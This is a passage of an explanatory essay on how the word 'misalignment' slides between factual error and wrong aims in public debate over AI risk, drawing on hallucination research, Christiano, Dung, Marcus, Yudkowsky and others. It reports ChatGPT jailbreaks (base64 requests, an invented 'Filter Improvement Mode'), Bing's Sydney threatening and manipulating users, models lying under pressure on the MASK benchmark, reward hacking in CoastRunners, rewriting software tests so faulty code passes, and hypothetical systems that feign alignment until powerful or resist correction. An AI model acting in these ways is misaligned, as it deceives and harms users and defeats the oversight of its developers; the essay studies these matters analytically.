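# How confusing factual errors with misalignment shapes the public debate over AI risk

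## Two meanings of misalignment

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get AI systems to act as people want them to. It became a practical concern with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text in turn. Researchers, companies and journalists call a system "misaligned" when it falls short, and they use the word for two quite different shortcomings. A system may simply get something wrong. Or training may have left it with a wrong aim, meaning a learned tendency to pursue something other than what its operator wants. (To speak of an aim in this way implies nothing about consciousness.)

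Public debate about AI risk often switches between the two meanings of misalignment. Some people take chatbots' false statements as a sign that alignment is failing, while others take them as a sign that AI is too weak to be dangerous. People who find current chatbots helpful and polite sometimes conclude that training on human feedback has solved the alignment problem.

### The narrow sense and the broad sense

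The narrow sense comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, a 2018 blog post by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." His model was a human assistant trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction or overlook a bad side effect and still be aligned, because Christiano meant the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Teaching the assistant more about the world would improve the assistant's work but not the assistant's alignment. Suppose the assistant buys apples, believing that the employer likes them, when the employer in fact prefers oranges. Christiano counted this as aligned behaviour because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted.

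He did not claim that the definition was very precise. It is unclear what "motive" or "trying" means for a machine, and he warned against inferring a system's motives directly from the objective that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people aim for it. He also accepted that a broader definition would be defensible, and researchers still disagree about whether to use one. Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment". His stereotypical bad case was a system that works at cross purposes to humanity because it wants a great many paperclips and people want to flourish.

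In the broad sense, a system is aligned to the extent that it does what people want, so every error makes it less aligned. A similar sense was in use from the start. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published the same year as Christiano's post, posed the problem as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user’s intentions", and required an agent to understand those intentions and robustly achieve them. The assistant who comes home with apples does not meet this requirement, despite passing Christiano's test.

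The best-known version of the broad sense comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Under honesty, they ask first for accurate information and then for calibration, which means that a system claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. By that standard, even a wrong date is a shortfall in alignment. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, adopt the same three criteria for businesses that install these systems. They list hallucinations, defined as factually incorrect or unfaithful responses, as a main alignment concern, and they mention lawyers sanctioned for citing fake cases as one consequence of poor alignment.

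*Beyond Words* (González and Nori, 2023), a paper from Microsoft Research, uses one formal test for both hallucination and misalignment. The test represents a user's question as a problem with a correct result, translates the model's answer into the same form, and checks whether the two are equivalent. It does not consider what the system was trying to do. If the two are not equivalent, the model counts as having hallucinated or as misaligned, depending on which kind of mismatch the chosen test of equivalence detects. For example, a model that answers 29 when asked for 12 + 13 has hallucinated, while one that answers "a tiger" is wrong and also misaligned, because its answer is not a number.

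A single document can use both senses. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues describe alignment as the overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes, and honesty as always *trying* to convey accurate information. They concede in a footnote that even a maximally aligned agent can fail to do what someone wants because it has a mistaken belief or lacks the ability, which is almost exactly Christiano's position. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a newsletter essay by an AI safety researcher, describes how the term's meaning shifted. It first meant getting an AI to want what its makers want, but once language models became products, researchers began to use it for getting the models to do what people want.

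### How a chatbot learns to answer

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. This produces a system that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, could translate "apple" into French if the user first typed a short list of translated fruit for it to extend. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. A central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022. Human raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns from thousands of these choices to give any answer a score that predicts how raters would judge it. The developers then adjust the chatbot over many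 rounds so that its answers score higher. This training increases predicted approval, which favours true answers only as far as raters can recognise them.

### One wrong date with three possible histories

Suppose two states signed a minor treaty in 1721. A user asks a chatbot for the year, and the chatbot answers 1719 without any sign of doubt. This is a factual error, and it is also a hallucination because the chatbot presented an invented date as true. In the broad sense, the system was to that extent misaligned, whatever produced the answer, because the user wanted the right year and did not get it. In the narrow sense, whether the system was misaligned depends on how the answer came about.

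The model may never have learned the year. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining leaves such gaps even when the training text contains no errors. It proves that the rate at which a model produces false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid, which is an easier task. (The exact bound subtracts two corrections, which are small when false answers far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) Unlike spelling, the dates of minor treaties mostly follow no pattern that a model can learn. If a date is missing from the training text, the model can sort true from false no better than chance, and the bound puts its error rate close to 100%. The paper also derives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there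 exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

When a model gets a fact wrong because it lacks the information and has no signal that the information is missing, it has made a mistake, which is not misalignment in the narrow sense. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They classify any harm that an AI system unknowingly causes as a mistake. Their example is an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions with little human direction) that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

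Alternatively, the model may have been unsure of the year and guessed, because training had rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an exam. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance however small *p* is. If a wrong answer lost one point, the average would be 2*p* − 1, and guessing would be better only when the odds of being right were better than even. Developers who tune their models to do well on the usual tests may thus be training them to bluff. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Human feedback can have the same effect. *On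 the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, that the model scoring the answers inherits this preference, and that the chatbot then learns to maximise apparent confidence rather than the accuracy its makers wanted.

Researchers disagree about whether a guess of this kind is a mistake or a small case of a wrong aim. Those who call it a wrong aim argue that the user wanted either the right year or an honest admission of not knowing, and training instilled a tendency to supply something else. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) takes this side and gives a formal account in which hallucination has the same structure as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear. In both, the system fails to separate its real objective from a proxy that is easier to observe, which is agreement in place of honesty for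 sycophancy and fluency in place of factual accuracy for hallucination.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) takes the opposite view. It reports that models which had learned to confess to intentional safety violations did not also confess to hallucinations. Its explanation is that even a model's internal states often lack the information needed to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, and no training can make a model report an error that it does not represent. If so, many apparent bluffs are gaps in knowledge. Christiano's warning also supports this view, since a reward for guessing during training does not by itself establish that the trained system is aiming at the reward.

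This dispute is partly about a factual question, how often a model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews several pessimistic explanations of hallucination, then counters them with the finding that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The rest of the dispute is about what "misalignment" means. Shah and colleagues reserve the word for harm that a system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent, but a footnote extends "knowingly" to cover an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, so it is arguable whether a trained habit of bluffing counts. Kalai and colleagues, who give the fullest account of guessing, use the broad sense, in which an "aligned" model signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates.

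The remaining history, in which the model represented 1721 and still answered 1719, is possible. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that recur under every phrasing from those that become correct when someone rewords the question without adding information. In the second case, the model must already have had the knowledge. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such cases in three small open models. They first found trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then asked the same questions in other, non-adversarial settings and collected the ones it now got wrong. As a check, they altered the model's internal activations to steer it towards factual answers, reasoning that steering can bring out only knowledge that is already present. Steering reduced errors made despite knowledge by up to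 22%, and errors from ignorance by less than 8%.

Here an error can count as misalignment in the narrow sense, but it doesn't always. Simhi and colleagues interpret the cases where the model had low confidence as failures of retrieval, much like when a person knows a name but can't recall it. Such failures show a lack of ability. An error counts as misalignment only if a learned tendency displaces the right answer. Shah and colleagues' example of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though it knows they are incorrect.

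Tests for lying compare what a model states with what it otherwise holds to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models under pressure to state something false, then asked them about the same matter neutrally to establish what they consistently believed. It counted a contradiction between the two as a lie. Ten models of early 2025 lied at rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Even a lie in this sense need not come from a wrong aim. Some of the pressure came from an imagined operator who wanted the falsehood, and a model that complied was trying to do what that operator wanted.

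### The three arguments set out

An argument equivocates when it uses a word in one sense in a premise and in another in its conclusion. Adding a bridging premise, a claim that connects the two senses, can often repair the argument, but that claim needs its own evidence. The argument that chatbot mistakes show alignment is failing runs as follows.

1. Chatbots make confident factual errors.
2. A system that makes such errors is misaligned.
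3. A misaligned system pursues something its operator does not want.
4. Therefore chatbots pursue something their operators do not want, and alignment is failing.

"Misaligned" has the broad sense in premise 2 and the narrow sense in premise 3. Someone who uses the broad sense throughout can conclude only that chatbots do not always behave as people want, which nobody denies. To reach line 4, the argument needs the bridging premise that errors come from wrong aims. That premise must hold for enough real errors that the answer 1719 in the treaty example is evidence of a wrong aim and not merely of a gap in the training text.

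The argument that the same mistakes show AI to be too weak to be dangerous turns on a different word.

1. An AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it were highly capable.
2. Chatbots fail at simple tasks.
3. A system that fails at simple tasks is not highly capable.
4. Therefore chatbots, and systems built on the same models, could not cause a catastrophe.

The failures in premise 2 are real. In ten trials in 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 put the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" at two or three, when there is one. But capability is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task, so calling a system capable is only meaningful if the task is specified. The evidence in premise 3 concerns counting letters or recalling dates, while "capable" in premise 1 refers to whatever a catastrophe would require, such as breaking into computer networks or carrying out a long plan.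 The bridging premise is that ability is even across tasks, so a system that fails at something easy for people will also fail at something hard for them. People who argue this way treat the wrong date as a lack of ability, whereas the previous argument treated it as a symptom of a bad aim.

Good behaviour is the starting point of the argument that human feedback has solved alignment.

1. RLHF produces chatbots that behave in ways people approve of.
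2. A system that behaves in ways people approve of is aligned.
3. An aligned system is trying to do what people want, so they can rely on it in new situations and with more power.
4. Therefore RLHF has solved alignment.

Between premises 2 and 3, "aligned" shifts from the broad sense to the narrow one. The same shift occurs at the same place in the argument about mistakes, but with the opposite result. The bridging premise is that approved behaviour reveals a system's aims and carries over to conditions unlike those of training. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes its definition of an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless as pragmatic, and records a general concern that the techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies that could emerge in subtler contexts.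 *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls finding out whether a system really is aligned the assurance problem, and holds that developers who describe a model as aligned mean that it seems aligned to them. An employer who sees only good work is in a similar position, because an assistant who wants to serve the employer and one who wants to please the employer will hand in the same work for as long as the employer can judge it.

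## The view that chatbot mistakes show alignment failing

People who take chatbot mistakes as evidence that alignment is failing often argue through a rhetorical question. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* asks what hope there is of controlling more advanced AI if nobody can yet reliably stop a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old to kill himself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued similarly on stage in December 2025. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said that "you can't really align them" because models told not to hallucinate do so anyway, and models told not to harm humans also do so anyway, or at least potentially.

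People who make the argument in this weak form show that developers do not get all the behaviour they want, which is misalignment in the broad sense, and conclude that control is hopeless. They do not explain why the behaviour went wrong. To obey "don't hallucinate", a model would need a way to detect which of its statements are false, and it may have none when the statement is about a date it never learned. Obeying "don't harm people" requires something else. Failure at one predicts failure at the other only if the two have a common cause, so people who make stronger forms of the argument try to name one. Some blame the training method, and others blame the aims that training instils.

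### Scott Alexander on ChatGPT

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote about it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI had relied on RLHF to keep the chatbot from producing offensive or dangerous text, but users had found many ways to get such text out of it. Alexander made three complaints about RLHF.

Alexander complained first that RLHF does not work very well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a story-writing model to leave out violent scenes, and had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, but that the rate would never reach zero. On that guess, 60,000 examples would cut failures about a thousandfold. ChatGPT had the same trouble despite OpenAI's much greater effort. It explained how to hotwire a car, but only if the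 user wrote the request in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. It told stories about Hitler if the prompt opened with what looked like a line of computer commands, and it described how to cook methamphetamine in an invented "Filter Improvement Mode".

These examples are failures to refuse, and they need not contain any factual error, since instructions for hotwiring a car may be accurate. A simple lack of ability does not explain them either, because ChatGPT could refuse the request when it was written in plain English, and it had to decode the base64 version to answer it. Whether ChatGPT was misaligned in the narrow sense depends on whose wishes count, because it did something the user wanted and OpenAI did not.

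Alexander next complained that RLHF can do damage even when it works, and his examples here are errors. He supposed that OpenAI's raters rewarded answers for being clear and authoritative, true, and inoffensive, and he looked at cases where these goals conflict. When ChatGPT lacked the answer to a question, it made one up, because sounding helpful took priority over telling the truth. When asked whether men are taller than women on average, it gave what he called an inoffensive lie, apparently because the true answer resembled an offensive one. He feared that penalising one fault would only push the model towards another.

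Alexander's last complaint was that a sufficiently intelligent AI could get around RLHF by behaving well while people watched and badly afterwards. ChatGPT's mistakes are not evidence for this. Alexander thought ChatGPT was far too "dumb" to plan such a thing, and offered the complaint as a prediction about later systems.

The complaint about conflicting goals comes closest to the premise that errors come from wrong aims. The height example fits that premise well, because a model trained on so much text had very probably learned the fact. The made-up answer fits it less well, because the model gave it partly because it lacked the information. But most of Alexander's case does not depend on the premise, because it is about the tools developers have for controlling their models. He argued that the leading companies cannot reliably control their chatbots, and said people at those companies had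 told him they had no better technique ready for the much smarter AIs of ten years later.

The case does need a different premise, that the tools will not improve enough before AI reaches the point where a single failure would be disastrous. Alexander worried about this but did not treat it as settled. He had heard rumours that more intelligent models behaved a little better, he expected OpenAI's strategy to work for its next few products, and he did not deny that RLHF could find the right balance between helpful, true and inoffensive answers.

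### Bing's "Sydney"

Two months later, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and became known by its code name, Sydney. Some of its faults were ordinary errors. The programmer Simon Willison described it inventing financial figures when a user asked it to compare companies. Another user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and the chatbot replied that the film would not come out until December 2022, although it also gave the current date as 12 February 2023. As the argument went on, it insisted that the year was 2022, said the user's phone might have a virus and wrote, "You have not been a good user".

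Other conversations involved no factual question. The chatbot told a user who had published its confidential instructions, "My rules are more important than not harming you". Kevin Roose, a reporter for the *New York Times*, asked whether it had dark desires, and it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected many of these exchanges on the forum LessWrong in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. His main point was that Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have fine-tuned the system surprisingly badly, since many of its failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's. He also raised what he called a scary hypothesis, that Bing used a larger model and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models.

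One reader commented that calling these examples misalignment was probably a mistake. A model that writes "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" is not necessarily computing ways to kill anyone, just as a citation it writes may not refer to a real case. On this view, the threats were themselves hallucinations, and evidence of misalignment in the narrow sense would be text optimised to cause harm, whether or not it succeeded. Hubinger replied that he had meant misaligned relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted, which the reader did not dispute. Both could be right, because Hubinger was using the broad sense of the term and the reader the narrow one.

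Participants still disagreed about how much the threats revealed. Another participant also doubted that the threats reflected any intent, but knew of no principled way to distinguish a hallucination from goal-directed planning, and so thought it overconfident to say that they implied nothing. Others pointed out that this distinction matters less when a model's text controls actions. A language model continues from what it has already written, so a model that can send web requests or direct a robot might carry out a threat it has made, even if it was only playing a role.

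The cause of Sydney's behaviour matters too. A commenter under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* argued that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, and cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the system more to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Another reader noted that if Microsoft did skip RLHF, Sydney's behaviour is not evidence that OpenAI's kind of RLHF fails. It would instead be evidence that companies under commercial pressure may leave out a remedy they already have.

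In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI risk, asked whether the episode was an early sign of that risk and answered "yes and no". His best guess was that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story from its training text and had not developed goals of its own. He thought the behaviour might be easy to fix and that Bing posed no risk of global catastrophe. But he was disturbed that nobody could clearly explain the behaviour, while companies were racing to build larger systems that they understood no better.

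Michael Edesess, a mathematician and economist, saw much less to worry about. In *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (2026), an opinion article for China Daily, he accused people who warn of extinction of leaping to that conclusion from Roose's conversation and similar incidents. He argued that the training text included many romance novels, so a question about dark desires led to words like those in a romance novel. In his view, the chatbot had done precisely what its makers designed it to do.

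Edesess was right that a declaration of love does not show that a chatbot has a lasting aim, and that the conversation alone cannot support a forecast of extinction. But he treated the training objective and the makers' wishes as the same thing. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely words, whereas Microsoft wanted a search assistant. A search assistant that tells a customer to leave his wife has gone wrong by Microsoft's standards. His explanation is therefore evidence against misalignment only in the narrow sense, and it explains how misalignment in the broad sense came about.

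### The invented court case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, give a more detailed account of how an error can arise from training. On the book's website, *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025) describes an AI that drafts a legal brief citing nonexistent court cases. They call this both a limitation and a misalignment.

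Their account begins with pretraining, which rewards a model for producing text close to what a person would have written. Lawyers fill their briefs with citations, each giving the names of the parties, a volume and page number, the court and the year. They do not write that they are unfamiliar with the relevant case law. A model that has learned what a brief looks like but does not know the precedents cannot reproduce the real citations, and the closest it can come is a citation in the right format with invented contents. Admitting ignorance would be more useful to the client but would look less like a real brief, so training reinforces whatever produces confident citations.

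A model can keep inventing legal precedents even after being told to say "I don't know" when appropriate. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it is then doing something like playing a lawyer who would admit ignorance if he were ignorant. The lawyer in the role knows the precedents, so the model doesn't admit ignorance and invents them instead. They conclude that the AI is trying to sound like a confident lawyer, while the user wants a brief that will stand up in court. The gap looks small now, but they expect such gaps to have huge consequences in smarter systems.

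This error requires both the "limitation" and the "misalignment". If the model knew the precedents, it would cite them, because real citations match real briefs better than invented ones do. If training had not favoured confident citations, the model could have left a gap or admitted ignorance. A better-informed model might therefore stop inventing cases even though the underlying tendency had not changed. Fewer errors would then be evidence of better knowledge rather than better aims.

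Yudkowsky and Soares qualify the word "trying" in a footnote. They say the AI might have an internal motive to imitate lawyers, it might have sixteen motives that together look like imitation, or the word "motivation" might not describe its machinery well. They think it is clearer that training on text prediction somehow left the AI with a behavioural disposition that nobody intended. They add that later training could in theory correct this, but that in practice training for user satisfaction has led models to flatter users, and the models still hallucinate.

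Because of the footnote, the account can support only part of the bridging premise. The account gives a plausible way for training to produce errors that are not just gaps in knowledge, and it fits the finding by Kalai and colleagues that the usual tests reward guessing. But a tendency to write confident citations in legal briefs may be only a habit tied to one kind of document. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned about systems that pursue an unwanted outcome across many situations, by whatever means work. The court case does not show that such a habit develops into this broader pursuit as systems become more capable, so their argument for that step has to come from elsewhere in the book.

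### Lack of ability or a different aim

Ozy Brennan, who writes the newsletter Thing of Things, suggests in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* that when an AI does something stupid, we should ask whether it cannot do better or whether its training directed it towards something else. Brennan imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret what its camera shows. Or it may have learned to shoot people with hats, because every soldier in its training data wore one and every civilian was bareheaded, and the child was wearing a hat. Better aim would make the first drone safer, but it would make the second more dangerous because that drone would hit more of the people it wrongly targets.

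Brennan classifies hallucination as misalignment because training rewards guessing even though models can output "I don't know" and can work out when they are uncertain. Brennan adds that internal patterns associated with lying become active when models hallucinate. If that were true of hallucinations in general, it would directly supply the premise connecting factual errors to misalignment. But Simhi and colleagues also found errors that came from ignorance, so Brennan's claim holds for only some hallucinations, and researchers would have to measure how many.

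Sycophancy passes the test more easily, since a model that agrees with a mistaken user is plainly able to write that the user is wrong. Coding failures are more mixed. An AI that rewrites a software test so that its faulty program passes may have learned to aim at passing tests. But Brennan concedes that a coding system sincerely trying to help may also miss something obvious to people, such as that an app for teaching children to read should not rely on written instructions. This is the same kind of mistake as in Christiano's example of the well-meaning assistant that brings home apples. One reader of the newsletter asked why every departure from ideal behaviour, including an ordinary software bug, should not then count as misalignment. The reader thought the concept was worth having only for a new kind of failure, in which a machine is actively hostile.

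*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), is the most systematic attempt to argue from present errors to future danger. Dung uses the narrow sense of misalignment and defines it in terms of what the designers want. A crude chess program that tries to win and loses is weak without being misaligned. An undesirable output is therefore evidence of misalignment only if a lack of capability can be ruled out as the cause, and Dung gives three reasons for ruling it out in ChatGPT's case.

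- The desired behaviour seems no harder than what the system already does. A model that writes fluent prose should be able to write prose without racial prejudice.
- A less capable system sometimes behaves better. A stronger model may pick up a subtle racist pattern in its training text that a weaker one would miss, so its greater ability makes its answer worse.
- Small changes to a prompt can improve the output. Asking GPT-3 to think a problem through step by step made it better at reasoning and mathematics, so, Dung argues, it had the necessary knowledge all along and had not been trying to use it.

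These reasons work better for offensive text than for false statements. Fluency does not help a model give a date it never learned, or notice that it never learned it. Dung's example of a stronger system behaving worse concerns prejudice, not factual accuracy. The argument from prompts has another weakness, because a better prompt can improve performance without changing what the system is trying to do. A student who solves a problem after a teacher suggests writing out the steps may have been willing to solve it before. Dung's example of a false statement, ChatGPT insisting that 47 is larger than 64, could be a mistake of this kind. In a footnote, he adds stronger evidence from studies in which a model's internal representations matched the truth better than its answers did.

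Much also depends on Dung's definition of a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he says that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. By this standard, ChatGPT's goal is probably a blend of predicting the next piece of text and earning approval from human raters, and neither is quite what OpenAI wanted. The bridging premise is easier to establish with this undemanding definition. Dung accepts that misalignment can't always be cleanly separated from lack of ability. A more capable ChatGPT might generalise better from its raters' feedback and so become more aligned, in which case some of its present failures are partly failures of ability.

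His other example avoids these difficulties. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for the game's score, expecting a high score to mean a good race. The agent found a spot where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same targets and crashing into a wall and another boat, and it scored more this way than it could have by racing as intended. Racing would have been easier. This is reward hacking, in which a system does well on the measure it was given but badly at the task the measure stood for. The example is much better evidence than a wrong date that training can instil a wrong aim.

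Dung infers from the two cases that misalignment tends to be hard to predict and fix, and is sometimes hard to detect. He also infers that it can arise under different training methods, that it usually makes a system less useful, and that machine learning produces some degree of it by default. He then asks what these features imply for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that surpasses people in some strategically important fields and is competent in many.

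He gives two reasons for reassurance. Developers have less reason to deploy a misaligned system, because it is less useful, and a more capable system may learn more accurately from feedback. But he also sees several dangers. People would find it harder to check the work of a system that surpassed them, for instance when trying to tell its real scientific discoveries from its hallucinations. A more capable system would also be better at exploiting flaws in its reward. If it understood its own situation, it might resist correction, or appear aligned until it was powerful enough to act otherwise.

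A system needs more than a goal in Dung's thin sense to resist correction. People can usefully describe ChatGPT as seeking approval without supposing that it plans ahead or would protect that goal from being changed. The last dangers Dung describes require a system that does both, so he has to argue separately that capable systems would come to have goals they plan for and protect. His reason is that staying in operation and gaining power are useful for almost any goal, and ChatGPT's falsehoods don't support that part of the argument. He concludes only that if people develop AGI in the coming decades, aligning it might be very difficult.

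### Claims that control is impossible

Some writers go further and say that no amount of effort could succeed. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, called alignment "a fool's errand" in January 2025, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He opened with Sydney's threats and similar outputs from later chatbots, and asked why developers had not solved the problem despite their enormous spending. His answer was that testing can never establish what a language model has learned. Compare a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power on 1 January 2026 and then to lie. Before that date, both behave identically in every test. There are infinitely many such alternatives, so no finite set of tests can exclude them all. (The date has passed, but any later one would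 serve just as well.)

This argument does not depend on chatbot mistakes. Even if no chatbot had ever threatened anyone or invented a fact, the truthful model and the treacherous one would still be indistinguishable before the chosen date. The examples of misbehaviour at the start of the article only make the conclusion feel familiar.

The proof shows that tests cannot give certainty, but neither can any other inference from the past to the future. Everything engineers have observed about a bridge is consistent with its standing until midnight and then collapsing, yet they rely on it because they have good reasons to think a collapse improbable. Arvan replies that a bridge does not conceal its defects, whereas an AI with bad goals would have reason to. The reply is a good one if the AI has such goals, but it does not show that training is likely to produce them. To conclude that alignment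 is hopeless, Arvan would need to show that developers can never make the treacherous alternatives improbable, and counting the alternatives does not show that. He also allows that "adequately aligned" behaviour is possible through the methods societies use with people, such as policing and social incentives.

The claim lost such qualifications as it spread. Later that month, PJ Media's *Do We Need AI 'Police' to Tame Large Language Model Behavior?* (2025) presented it to a political readership alongside a chatbot's threat to send an army of drones after a user. Live Science republished Arvan's article as *If any AI became 'misaligned' then the system would hide it*, with a headline calling control "a fallacy".

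Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is often cited for a similar claim of impossibility. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) gives arguments and evidence that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI. He also notes that nobody has formally proved that control is possible. He emphasized this second point when he published a book on the subject in 2024. Newsweek quoted him asking why so many researchers assume that the problem is solvable when there is "no evidence for that, no proof". His publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, concludes that nobody should develop AI without such a proof.

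That conclusion is about who bears the burden of proof, and one can accept it while thinking that a solution exists. Another opinion article in Scientific American turned it into the much stronger claim that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem. Its reasoning was that people cannot understand or predict even today's AI, so there is no hope of controlling something smarter. But the lack of proof that a problem is solvable does not prove it unsolvable. The word "fully" also matters, because people do not fully control aircraft or power stations and still make them safe enough to use. Yampolskiy's paper itself includes a warning that "cannot" is an enormously strong word, with flying machines and journeys to the Moon as examples of things once thought impossible.

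Gary Marcus argues from mistakes more directly than Arvan or Yampolskiy. In *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, Marcus (2025) gave as his first premise that "Alignment without the capacity to follow rules is hopeless". He reasoned that a system that cannot reliably follow the rules of chess cannot be relied on to follow a law against harming people. His second premise was that language models cannot reliably follow rules. In tests by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, even o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, had trouble with the rules of chess, although such models can state those rules correctly. Marcus also cited failures at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. He presented this as an argument to consider and did not call for a pause himself.

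Unlike Brennan and Dung, Marcus does not try to show that errors come from wrong aims. In *LLMs: Dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous*, an essay from the same month, he wrote that language models do not really lie, because they do not really have intentions, and that none of them "wants" to kill anyone. They can still issue instructions that would be deadly if someone or something carried them out. He attributes their trouble with chess to a lack of ability, arguing in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that they do not build a stable internal model of the world, even of a game whose rules have not changed for ages.

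His argument therefore uses the broad sense of alignment throughout. An unreliable system can be dangerous whatever its goals. But the argument also assumes that rule-following is a single ability, so that failure in one domain predicts failure in another, which is doubtful. To play legal chess, a model has to keep track of up to 32 pieces as they move, whereas to refuse a request for help with a weapon, it has to recognise what the request is for. A model could be good at either of these and bad at the other.

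Even if the premise holds, an inability to follow rules is a limitation that better systems might overcome, and Marcus expects some will. He sees almost no hope of taming language models, but he sees hope in building alternatives that are more transparent and easier to instruct.

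## The view that chatbot mistakes show AI is too weak to be dangerous

Marcus sees danger in a language model that cannot follow the rules of chess. The same failure can also reassure people, because a machine that loses track of a chessboard seems unlikely to outwit humanity.

### Long plans and small errors

The argument that chatbot mistakes show AI is too weak to be dangerous is strongest for long plans. To cause a catastrophe by pursuing a wrong aim, an AI system would probably have to carry out many actions, such as breaking into computers, obtaining money, hiding its activity and responding when people tried to stop it. Suppose the plan has 500 steps, the system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins everything. The chance of completing the plan is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so a system that gets nearly every step right can still fail at almost every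 plan of this length. It would do better if it noticed and repaired its errors, but a chatbot that confidently cites an invented court case has not noticed its error. People who warn of catastrophe would have to show that a system can plan and work reliably, and a system that fails at tasks a child can do has not demonstrated either ability.

In this form, the argument assumes only that whatever causes the simple mistakes would also spoil the steps of a long plan. It does not require AI to be equally capable at all tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that building a moon rocket takes long chains of thinking with a very low error rate, and that a tendency to make things up is a big hindrance to major scientific breakthroughs.

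### Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, liked to compare AI systems with pets. When a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote in May 2024 about the need to learn how to control AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied on X that researchers should first have some inkling of how to build something smarter than a house cat. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he thinks cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some reasoning ability and a capacity for planning, and that today's AI has none of these.

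That October, LeCun told Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal* that the threat was "complete B.S." Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* quotes the passage in which Mims asked whether people should fear that AIs will *soon* grow powerful enough to be a hazard. TechSpot left out "soon" and reported the question as whether AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity. LeCun's answer seems more sweeping when the question isn't limited to the next few years.

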